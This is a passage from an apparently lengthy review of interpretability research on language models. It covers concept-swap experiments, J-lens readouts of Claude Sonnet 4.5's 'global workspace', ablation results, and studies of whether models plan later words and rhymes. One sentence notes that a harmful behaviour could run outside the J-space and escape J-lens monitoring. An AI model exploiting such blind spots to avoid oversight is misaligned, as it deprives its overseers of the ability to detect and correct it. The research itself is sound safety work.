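In the first row, the swap succeeds even though a quarter of the original support for "Austin" came from the shortcut, so a successful swap doesn't rule out a shortcut. In the other two rows, the model is the same, and only the strength of the intervention determines whether the swap counts as a success.

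For a swap of strength α, the score of "Sacramento" is αx and the score of "Austin" is d + (1 − α)x. The answer flips when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to

x / (x + d) > 1 / (2α).

The left side is the share of the original support that came through Texas. If the answer flips at normal strength, this share was more than a half. If it flips at double strength, the share was more than a quarter. Zahedi and colleagues added a fourfold California component in Gemma, which gives a score of 4x against d, so the chain could have supplied just over a fifth of the original support. Stronger swaps can detect weaker chains, but success then sets a lower minimum for how much the model normally relies on the chain.

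These thresholds hold only if the effects simply add up, no third answer interferes, later layers don't compensate, and the vectors capture the whole route through Texas. Real models probably break all of these conditions to some extent, so the thresholds can help interpret a flip but can't be used to measure a particular model.

Scores are more informative than flips because a swap can lower an answer's score without changing the top answer. In the first row of the table, the score for "Austin" falls from 4 to 1, so the size of the chain is 3. In the second row, it falls from 3.5 to 2, which shows a chain of size 1.5 even though the answer hasn't changed.

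### The step from Dallas to Texas

A swap replaces the result of the first hop, so it tests how the model uses the replacement in the second hop, from state to capital. It provides little evidence about how the model got to Texas.

What a successful swap proves depends on the method. In a feature swap, researchers set the California features to a value they choose, which could produce "Sacramento" even if the model had never represented Texas. A coordinate swap does little unless the source concept is present, so its success shows that the model had represented Texas, but not that it did so by working out which state contains Dallas.

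According to Nanda, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts at the word "Jordan", before it can know that a question about sport will follow. "Dallas" could bring up Texas in the same way, whatever the question asks. This would be consistent with the neuron experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the group of neurons for the word "state" was the only one that could not change the top answer when scaled. Using Texas would still count as a latent step, but the model would associate Texas with the city automatically, and the words "the state containing" would contribute little to that first hop.

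To test the first hop, researchers have to change its input and observe the intermediate. Lindsey and colleagues did this by suppressing the Dallas features. In the LLaMA-2 experiments, researchers changed the subject or, in the stricter version, the relation.

Researchers could also test both hops at once by replacing Dallas with Oakland while clamping the representation of Texas at its original value. If the city affects the answer only through the state, the model should still output "Austin". Take the numbers from the table and assume that Oakland is as strongly associated with Sacramento as Dallas is with Austin. If the chain contributes 3 and the direct route 1, "Austin" would score 3 and "Sacramento" 1. If the chain contributes 1.5 and the direct route 2, "Sacramento" would score higher, 2 to 1.5, even though the state hasn't changed, which would reveal the shortcut. The test depends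 on the clamp holding the whole representation of Texas, and the results on 90 prompts suggest that a single J-lens vector would not be enough.

Nanda makes a related distinction between finding the variables a model stores and finding the algorithm that computes them. He thinks the J-lens finds the variables, but that researchers can learn little about the algorithm from it beyond what they can infer from reading and changing those variables. A successful swap identifies Texas as a variable the model uses, but leaves most of the computation before and after it unexplained.

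### Which prompts the evidence comes from

A successful swap on one prompt, however strong the evidence, doesn't show how often models work this way. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs were useful for only about a quarter of prompts, and they call their published cases a biased sample. Checking the graphs with interventions guards against a wrong account of a chosen prompt, but it can't correct for how the prompts were chosen.

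Suppose a team draws graphs for 100 two-hop questions, can read 25 of the graphs, and finds a chain in all 25. The number of questions with a chain could be anywhere from 25 to 100. The readable graphs may also contain a larger share of chains than the rest, since a neat sequence of features such as Dallas, Texas and Austin is probably easier to recognise than a diffuse association.

The 50 questions in the J-lens experiment are better evidence of how common chains are, because the team counted failures and picked the replacement concepts at random. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of these questions correctly, and every intermediate had a one-token name. The success rate of up to 70% applies to questions like these, and probably not to the harder two-hop questions that models often get wrong.

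The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the Anthropic paper, write with their colleagues that exchanging a concept and watching the reasoning change to match "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They are mainly cautious about the parallels with the human mind. Language models do have an experimental advantage, because researchers can repeat the same intervention on the same model as often as they like, with every other condition unchanged. This makes it easier to establish what happened on one prompt, but it doesn't make the prompts more representative.

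### What a failed swap shows

A swap that leaves the answer at "Austin" doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the vectors may capture only part of the route through Texas. In the two-route arithmetic, if they capture half of it, a swap at normal strength moves half of x to "Sacramento" and leaves the other half with "Austin". The two capitals then tie, so any additional support for "Austin" keeps it on top, even if the model hardly uses a shortcut.

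The Anthropic team found that some swaps fail because of the choice of vectors. They tested 112 swaps on two-hop questions, 59 of them between concepts whose names span several tokens. J-lens swaps succeeded much less often on these than on concepts with one-token names. Swaps with the template lens, which has a vector for each whole word, worked about equally well on both. The model was evidently using many of the concepts with longer names, but in a form that the J-lens vectors didn't match.

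The lens can also miss concepts with short names. Nanda expects a model to use one consistent direction for a concept when many parts of the model read and write that concept. If only one part reads what another produces, the two may use a format that doesn't resemble the shared direction. A model could answer a well-practised two-hop question this way, taking a latent step that a standard swap can't detect.

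The model's answer after a failed swap helps explain why the swap failed. In the test that exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers, the model usually kept its original answer when a swap failed, but the answer for the new concept had often risen in the ranking. In those cases the swap had the right effect but was too weak, which is why doubling its strength helped. If the new answer doesn't rise at all, the model may not use the concept to reach its answer, or the researchers may have intervened after the model had already used it. An unrelated third answer suggests that the intervention damaged the computation.

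Failing to find a mechanism is, in general, weak evidence that it is absent. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing dangerous in a model with their methods would justify only a very modest increase in confidence that it was safe, because they might well have missed the problem. A failed swap is much more informative when the same edit works elsewhere. If exchanging two concepts at the same layers changes the answer to one question about a text as expected but has no effect on another, the vectors probably represent the concepts adequately, and it is more likely that the second answer doesn't depend on the concept in that form.

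## Cases where the concept is present but swapping it changes nothing

Two experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* apply the same swap to several tasks, so its success on one helps to interpret its failure on another. In each, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text and tasks that all depend on the same fact about that text. The swap changed the model's behaviour on some tasks but not on others.

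### A passage that never names its language

The first experiment used short prose passages whose language is obvious but never stated. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depends on knowing it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changes language partway through. The researchers swapped the J-lens coordinates of the passage's language and another language on the tokens of the question. The table shows a Spanish passage with Spanish swapped for French.

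| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

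Across eight passages, the answers in the first four rows followed the swap on essentially every trial, while answers in the last two tasks were largely unaffected. In the earlier test on countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps tended to fail when the source concept was only weakly present. Weak presence can't explain the failures here, because the language's name appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four kinds of task.

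The explanation in *J-Space* is that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, and the swap disrupts only the one used for explicit report and flexible reasoning. This is probably right, but the experiment doesn't identify the other route. The model might represent Spanish in directions outside the J-space. It might not need to represent the language as a whole, since the vocabulary and grammar of the preceding sentences already favour Spanish words. Or it might use the J-lens direction for Spanish but read it from the passage, where the swap was not applied.

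The inserted French sentence is weaker evidence than the continuation, because a coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts without removing either. If the representations at the question tokens contain a lot of Spanish and a little French, after the swap they contain a lot of French and a little Spanish. A model that used these representations to detect a second language would still answer "Yes".

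### Counting the characters in a line

Many plain-text documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that continues one has to track the length of the current line. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe this count as routine information that stays out of the J-space unless a task explicitly requires it.

The Anthropic team tested this with eleven passages and three tasks. The model had to continue the passage, report the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. At every token position, the researchers replaced each number in the forties with its counterpart in the sixties and clamped the result.

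| Task | Number tokens in the J-lens | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks lines at about the right width | Unchanged |
| Report the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The reported count moved to within one of 66, the exact counterpart. The first-letter task is the most informative because the model uses the number without writing it. The other passages showed the same pattern.

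However, the evidence that line breaking bypasses the J-space comes mainly from the absence of numbers in the J-lens readouts, and the unchanged line breaks add little to it. If the J-lens shows no number, the source and target coordinates are probably both near zero, so the swap has almost nothing to exchange. The model must be tracking the width somehow, since it breaks its lines correctly, but in a form that the J-lens doesn't show.

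Neither experiment tested a swap at every position while the concept was readable. The concept was readable in the Spanish experiment, but the swap covered only the question. The line-length swap covered every position, but the concept wasn't readable during the task that mattered.

An arithmetic example comes closer to closing both gaps. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the team built an attribution graph out of J-lens vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It contained 21, 42 and 49, as well as "seventeen" and "doubled". They then swapped these concepts at every token position:

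- Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.
- Replacing 42 with 63 also made 70 the top answer, since 63 + 7 = 70.
- Replacing 21 with 63 produced 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.
- Replacing 17 or 4 had essentially no effect.

Replacing 21 with 63 gave a different answer from replacing 42 with 63, so later computation was using each number in its own place in the sum. The researchers conclude that the first addition, 4 + 17, happens outside the J-space. But they made these swaps only in the upper half of the layers. If the model had already used the 17 by then, swapping it came too late, just as edits to a country's vector in Gemma stopped working after the handoff. Swapping in earlier layers might not settle the question either, since J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

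### Why the answer depends on the task

Other experiments from the same team support the idea that a model can hold one fact in two forms. In one, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked it beforehand to predict the next word, it chose an adjective, "unacceptable", but the J-lens showed no word for adjectives. When they instead asked beforehand which part of speech would come next, it answered "adjective", and the lens showed adjective-related words at three positions in the passage.

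In another experiment, the researchers showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They measured the strength of "python" in the J-lens and the reading of a probe for Python code from which they had removed the J-space part. Across four properties (programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capital letters), the instruction typically raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations, but it moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six, yet "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. The lens and probe readings can therefore vary separately.

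Whether a model uses a concept therefore depends on the task and the prompt. Claude uses its J-lens representation of Spanish to pick an author, but apparently not to continue writing in Spanish. Similarly, changing the model's answer to "the capital of the state containing Dallas" by swapping out Texas doesn't show whether the model uses Texas when it continues a news story set in Dallas.

The Anthropic team warns that a harmful behaviour might run without the J-space if training had reinforced it enough, so researchers who monitor the J-lens could miss it.

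### Removing the J-space across fourteen tasks

To find out which abilities need the J-space, the team removed most of its contents at once. At each token position, over a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the activation's component along each. They left in place any vector for one of the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that a wrong answer would reflect damage to the reasoning and not the deletion of the answer itself. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

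On the 50 two-hop questions from the swap experiments, heavy removal lowered Sonnet 4.5's score from nearly perfect to near zero. On ordinary documents, the same procedure changed the next-word prediction at far fewer positions. Where the prediction did change, it had usually depended on something the model had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and the model wrote something fluent but generic instead.

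The full comparison covered fourteen tasks.

| Effect of heavy removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near normal | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a text (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
| Score well below that of an unaltered Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia questions (TriviaQA), analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |
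| Smaller loss with written steps than without | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), solved with written steps and answered directly |

The mathematics result is the cleanest comparison because both conditions use the same problems. The researchers suggest that a model that writes down its intermediate results no longer has to hold them in the J-space, since it can read them back from the text.

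Deleting any ten directions at every position might damage a model. As a control, the team removed random directions over the medium range of layers. For heavy removal, the best evidence against general damage is that the model still answered multiple-choice questions at its usual level. In a separate experiment on how models describe experiences, removing the J-space sharply reduced experiential language, while disturbances of the same size in other directions left it near normal.

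The results are also harder to interpret because most of the surviving tasks offer a short list of possible answers, and SQuAD provides the answer in the text. Suppose that removal lowers the score of the right answer from 5 to 3. On a multiple-choice question whose other options score 2 or less, the model is still right. If it has to produce the answer unaided, a word that wasn't among those options may score 4 and be chosen instead. Part of the gap between MMLU and TriviaQA, which both test factual knowledge, could come from this difference in format.

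### Whether "automatic" explains the difference

The Anthropic team describes the tasks that don't need the J-space as automatic, by analogy with things people do without deliberate attention. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not needing the J-space. Under that definition, saying that the swap didn't change the Spanish continuation because continuation is automatic only repeats that the swap didn't change it. The label can explain the result only if researchers have a way to decide which tasks are automatic before they see the result.

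Practice may explain which tasks are automatic. Models are trained to continue text, including its line breaks, but hardly any document involves giving the first letter of a character count. This explanation sorts the line-length tasks correctly, but it works less well for factual recall. The researchers list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, and few facts can be better practised than the capital of France. Yet when they swapped one country for another in one-step questions like this, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 cases. Removing the J-space also hurt performance on TriviaQA, which is largely factual recall.

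Some of this conflict may come from treating two tests as one. A swap tests whether the J-space can redirect an answer, while removal tests whether the model needs the J-space to produce it. If the J-space adds 3 to the score for "Paris" and another route adds 2, removing the J-space leaves "Paris" on top, but swapping France for China in the J-space makes "Beijing" win 3 to 2. Recall would then count as automatic by the removal test but not by the swap test, so the label "automatic" is too coarse on its own.

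The researchers also propose a more specific criterion, that a model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever later computation the prompt specifies. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space, and that they chose tasks for these experiments where the distinction seemed clear. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* credits the workspace hypothesis with useful predictions but cautions that it is easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of such results.

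Tests from human psychology avoid this circularity because psychologists settled what counts as deliberate control long before the J-lens existed. Dehaene and Naccache proposed several, including the inclusion/exclusion test, in which people either produce a primed response or deliberately avoid it. Avoiding it takes conscious control. The Anthropic team gave Claude sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude had to name either the country described or a different one.

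The experiment used 63 items on which the model could normally both name an implied concept (such as "France") and avoid it when instructed. After the concept's J-lens vector was deleted in the early part of the J-space's range of layers, the model could still name the concept, but it failed to avoid it about five times as often. Deleting the vector of another concept from the same category had a significantly smaller effect. In late layers, deleting the implied concept's vector made the model less likely to say the concept under either instruction.

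This supports a real difference between flexible and automatic use, because avoidance was designated the controlled task before the test. It also complicates the Spanish result, where naming the language was one of the tasks whose answers changed with the swap. Naming a concept evidently doesn't require its J-lens vector at every depth, so even the category "explicit report" is too broad to predict which intervention will matter.

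Another proposal adapts trace conditioning, in which an animal or person learns that one stimulus predicts another. This learning can happen without awareness if the two stimuli overlap in time, but it requires awareness if a gap of a second or two separates them. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last (whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last), and the number of unrelated words between them varies. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that removing the J-space impairs the prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent. Gap length is a criterion that doesn't depend on the result of any swap. A longer gap probably also makes the task harder, though, so the comparison will be convincing only if the unaltered model does equally well at every length.

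## What counts as planning a later word

In the experiments so far, researchers changed a concept that the model had inferred from text it had already read, such as a state or a language. A model may also represent a word it has not yet written and produce next words that fit it. Researchers disagree about how much of this is needed to count as planning.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits. They say such a context licenses the word, as "an" licenses "accountant" but not "baker".

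They require both because planning means working out the steps towards a goal, and representing the goal is not itself a step. Their hard case is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it has read only as far as "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the first condition is met. But the next word, "is", fits any capital, and a model with no knowledge of Austin could write it. If the Austin representation does not help cause "is", the model has only looked up the answer early.

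Hanna and Ameisen argue this case but don't test it. A simple test would be to remove the Austin representation and see whether "is" becomes less likely. Whether a case counts as planning depends as much on the sentence as on the model. In the three tasks they did test, the later word determines the form of the next word.

| Text so far | Next word | Later word | Does the later word decide the next one? |
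|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Texas | is | Austin | No |
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | Yes |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | Yes |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") | el | pulpo ("octopus") | Yes |

*What's the plan?* uses the same two terms more loosely. It defines forward planning as creating a representation that encodes something about a later word, and calls the planning "successful" only if the representation affects the output. A representation that the model never uses could therefore count as forward planning under this definition but not under the other paper's.

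### Later words that a probe can read

Much of the earlier work looked only for the goal. In 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues decoded upcoming tokens from a model's activations, though they did not call this planning. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes probes that predict properties of a whole response, such as its length, from the prompt alone. The researchers conclude from the probes' success that the model plans its response.

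Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the later output of a model that always writes the same token, or one that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though neither model has to plan. For a more realistic counterexample, they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A small probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals Llama 3 8B would choose, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer (F1 is an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect).

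Hanna and Ameisen then copied the last token's activations, at every layer, from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In each model they tested, the output switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all. So the information the probe read mostly didn't determine the animal. The models may still have used information from earlier words in the prompt, whose activations weren't replaced. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that there was a plan anywhere, because the new sentences did nothing to prepare for a particular animal. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

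How far ahead a probe can predict also depends on the text. Ma and Rui tested probes on passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary documents. The probes became steadily less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guesses based on word frequency. Texts with a predictable structure, such as rhymes, are therefore a special case.

### Words the model would write anyway

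Even when a model represents a later word early, it may write the word for some other reason. The test is to remove the early representation and see whether the word still appears. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) do this by finding features that promote a word the model will write later and subtracting them at an earlier position. They call it planning only if the later word disappears, the next token changes, and so does at least one token between the next token and the later word. They call it improvising if the features matter only at the position just before the word.

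They applied this to short programming tasks that Google's small Gemma-2-2B model could solve. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python numbers as item 1. After the model wrote "sorted", features promoting "1" were already active. Subtracting them made the model close the bracket where it normally writes a comma, and "1" never appeared. On other tasks, and sometimes on the next token of the same task, the model improvised instead of planning ahead.

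Nainani and colleagues use a third category, "can't say", for cases their test cannot settle. In one case, the later word was "for", which also appeared in the prompt, so the features might have reflected the earlier "for" rather than the later one. They also set aside cases where the subtraction produced nonsense.

Some of the cases they accept are doubtful too. One program computes the nth tetrahedral number from the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and they trace the plan for the "2" back to the first layer at the word "find" in the task description. At that position the model has seen nothing after "find". If the description has the usual wording ("find the nth tetrahedral number"), the model had not yet read what it was supposed to find, so it could hardly have been planning the formula. The procedure is weak because it only requires the later word to disappear, whereas a swap would have to produce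 a particular new one.

### Information stored early for later use

A model can also compute something at one position that becomes useful several words later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. In pre-caching, training rewards the model for storing information that does not help with the current prediction but will help with a later one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and some of it happens to be useful later.

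They separated the two by training models in which errors on later tokens could not influence what earlier positions learned to compute. Such a "myopic" model can leave breadcrumbs but has no incentive to pre-cache. On a made-up task that required storing intermediate values in advance, the myopic models failed and ordinary ones succeeded. On ordinary text, the difference was small. They compared three versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters by their prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better):

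- The ordinary model scored 3.28.
- The myopic model scored 3.40.
- A model that could see only the current token scored 5.33.

Myopic training therefore reduced the benefit the model got from seeing earlier text by only about 6% (0.12 out of 2.05). The reduction grew with model size in the Pythia models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters, so pre-caching probably matters more in larger models.

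Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third source of early information, which they call circuit sharing. A language model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful at some positions can also appear at others where it does nothing. A later word could therefore be readable at an early position as a by-product of this sharing.

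These explanations concern why training produced a representation, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's conditions concern what the representation does, so answering one question doesn't settle the other. A stored intermediate value is pre-cached but isn't a plan for any particular word. A representation of "accountant" helps predict the very next word, because it favours "an" over "a". Training a model only to predict the next word would therefore reward it, so it could be a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' sense and still meet both conditions for planning.

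### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and the researchers checked them by hand and rewrote some. Each prompt ends just before the article. The right article is "a" for 353 prompts and "an" for 105, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore report recall separately for each article, meaning the share of prompts needing that article for which the model wrote it.

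| Model size | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" | Planned-word features on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Above 0.8 | 0 (always "a") | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Above 0.8 | In between, rising with size | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 | Many, whether right or wrong |

To see how the models chose, the researchers built attribution graphs using a transcoder for each layer. In the 14B model, the description of someone who handles financial records activates features for "accountant". These activate features that promote "an", and the model writes "an". The "accountant" features respond to the word in any context, not only when the model is planning.

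They then intervened on the planned-word features at the last token before the article. Where a model had chosen the correct article, they set those features to zero, which made that article less likely only when it was "an". Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they raised the features to five times their normal activation. This greatly increased the probability of "an" on prompts that needed it, but again had almost no effect on prompts that needed "a".

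"A" is much more common than "an" in English, and the models seem to write it unless something pushes them towards "an". On prompts that need "a", a model may well represent the coming noun, but it would write the same article without that representation. The experiment is therefore evidence of backward planning only for the "an" prompts, which are fewer than a quarter of the set.

As a baseline, the researchers did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen features active at the same token. Setting them to zero sometimes hurt performance, and raising them fivefold did not help. General damage could therefore explain part of the harm from removing the planned-word features, so the improvement from raising those features is the stronger result.

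The boost also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often chose the wrong article. Those models evidently have the connection from the noun to "an" but don't always activate the noun strongly enough to use it. Hanna and Ameisen call these mechanisms nascent.

### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The verb task uses 360 small subtraction problems, such as the one about the dogs. All the models correctly wrote "are" when more than one animal was left. When one was left, the two smallest models failed to write "is", the 4B model scored slightly below chance, and the models from 8B upwards were always right. Zeroing or raising the planned-number features again changed the verb only for the less common form, "is". The features also appeared more often for 1 than for larger numbers.

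The smaller models could work out how many animals were left. When the researchers supplied the verb, even the wrong one, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". But they did not use that number to choose the verb themselves. This is the best illustration of why Hanna and Ameisen want two conditions, because a test of whether a model gets the right number would have missed the difference.

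The Spanish results were weaker. Recall of "la", the less common article in that test, rose with model size but never passed 0.6, and changing the planned-word features had little effect. The researchers found few such features, and those they found often responded to the English word, such as "octopus", which has no grammatical gender to determine the article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is less capable in Spanish than in English or Chinese. That is plausible. Because there were so few features to change, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the models plan in Spanish by other means.

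In Chinese, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". The researchers used ten sentences with different nouns and swapped the planned-word features between them, for example suppressing "bird" and injecting "painting". The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. The sample is small, but this is the only one of their agreement tests that swaps one planned word for another.

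### Does the noun itself push towards "an"?

The "accountant" features might favour "an" directly. Each feature writes a vector into the residual stream, and that vector could happen to point partly towards the output direction for "an". If a general mechanism also promotes both articles, the two effects together would be enough for the model to produce "an", without any later step that works back from the noun to its article.

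Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planned-word features while holding the model's other features at their normal values, which leaves only the direct effect. Suppose "a" scores 5 and "an" scores 4, and the "accountant" features contribute 0.2 to the score of "an" directly and 0.5 through later features. Multiplying the "accountant" features by five adds 0.8 directly and 2 indirectly, so "an" reaches 6.8 and the model writes "an". With the later features held fixed, "an" reaches only 4.8 and the model still writes "a".

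In the real test, zeroing the features did less harm than before, and raising them now made the answer worse as often as better. Most of the effect must therefore go through later features, such as the ones that promote "an". In another check, the researchers raised planned-word features while the models continued simple stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so the features evidently don't promote an article wherever they are active. These results answer the objection well for English. In Chinese, the direct effect was about half the full effect, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

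The same objection is harder to dismiss for *What's the plan?*, which reports a similar effect in all 23 models it covers, starting at 1 billion parameters. The researchers built a mean-difference vector from questions whose answer is "heart" and questions whose answer is "eye", and used it to steer the models towards "heart". The models then wrote "heart" more often and shifted from "an" to "a". But the two sets of questions differ in their article as well as their noun, so the vector may promote "a" directly rather than through the planned noun. The study has no test that blocks one of these routes while leaving the other intact. This may partly explain why it finds planning in much smaller models than Hanna and Ameisen do.

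### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

A model might also store "an accountant" as one expression that takes several tokens. Writing "an" would then involve no planning, just as writing the first half of a long word does not. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", which nobody would expect a model to store as a unit.

The reply assumes that the number determines the verb, but a model could also detect that the answer is singular without representing "1". *What's the plan?* tests this possibility in Gemma 3 27B, with questions such as how many keys are left if 4 of 7 are lost. Steering the model from 3 towards 1 on that question made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. Adding "is" to the prompt never produced "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb.

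The averages are less convincing. Across all test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. On questions whose answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb 52.8% of the time but never changed the number, so the vector probably carries some information about singular and plural that is separate from the count. Hanna and Ameisen's result for Qwen-3 supports their reply better, because they changed features for the number itself and the verb changed as a result.

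Their data on nouns are more direct evidence against this objection. When they gave models the wrong article, the best of them still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, as in "a accountant". A model that stored "an accountant" only as a single unit would not do this, so the models must represent the noun at least partly on its own. Some very common phrases may still be stored as single units.

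In all of these tasks, however, the planned word comes immediately after the word it shapes. This is the shortest distance the definition allows, and a model could manage it by learning a separate rule for each kind of agreement. To prepare a whole line of verse for its last word, a model would have to keep the planned word active for longer and adapt many more words to it.

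## Swapping a planned rhyme word

In the carrot couplet, six words come between the line break and "rabbit", whereas in the "an accountant" example no words came between the plan and the word it shaped. A model could produce the same rhyme without planning it, so researchers have to change the planned word and see how much of the line changes.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "rabbit" by drawing an attribution graph backwards from that word. An important group of features was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If the model had improvised, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning should have combined at the end of the second line instead. Features on the word "it" respond to rhymes with "it", "et" or "eet". At the line break, they activate features for two candidate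 words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these strengthen the features that promote "rabbit" six words later.

To swap the planned word, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature they had found in another poem. They did this at one token position at a time and recorded the probability of the final word. That probability changed only when they intervened at the line break, so that token is the planning site. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active nowhere else in the prompt, so there was nothing to suppress at other positions. The evidence that those positions don't matter comes from injecting "green", which had no effect there.

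To study backward planning, the team drew another graph, this time for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break also appear in this graph and promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suits the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The team also had the model generate the whole line again, 500 times for each intervention, and the structure of the line changed along with its ending.

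In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" led the model to end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme as well as the model's own choice.

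The 70% figure is good evidence of forward planning but weaker evidence of backward planning, because it counts only how the line ends. The words "Upon the meadow's verdant" prepare the reader for a colour, but in a poem about a bot named Claude, the "green" injection produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words would suit almost any adjective. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may also include close substitutes.

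Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The CLT may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not have planned those lines. The injections don't distinguish these explanations, because a model might follow an inserted plan even in a poem where it would not have made one. Suppressing the model's own "rabbit" features is better evidence of what it normally does, but the detailed results come from a single couplet.

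In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers later replaced the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed "coming fight" to "morning light". Because the two words rhyme, the swap preserved the rhyme, which the "green" injection could not do. The word before the rhyme also changed, as backward planning predicts, since "morning" goes much better with "light" than with "fight". This is one example, and the poetry results were among those that Nanda could not replicate on Qwen 3.6 27B.

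### Changing the rhyme from the end of the first line

In open models, several groups have changed the representation at the end of the first line and checked whether the second line ends on a different rhyme.

*What's the plan?* covers the most models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from one family to another, they computed a mean-difference vector from 85 lines of each family, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token. On the remaining 20 lines per family, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed correctly without steering. Only the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest rhymers, did so much less often. The researchers picked the layer and token with the largest effect for each model,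 so the results show the best case for steering.

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the next line. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel. After "Whispers of dread in the quietest breath," for example, the 14B model ended its line with "death", while the 8B model ended with "tread".

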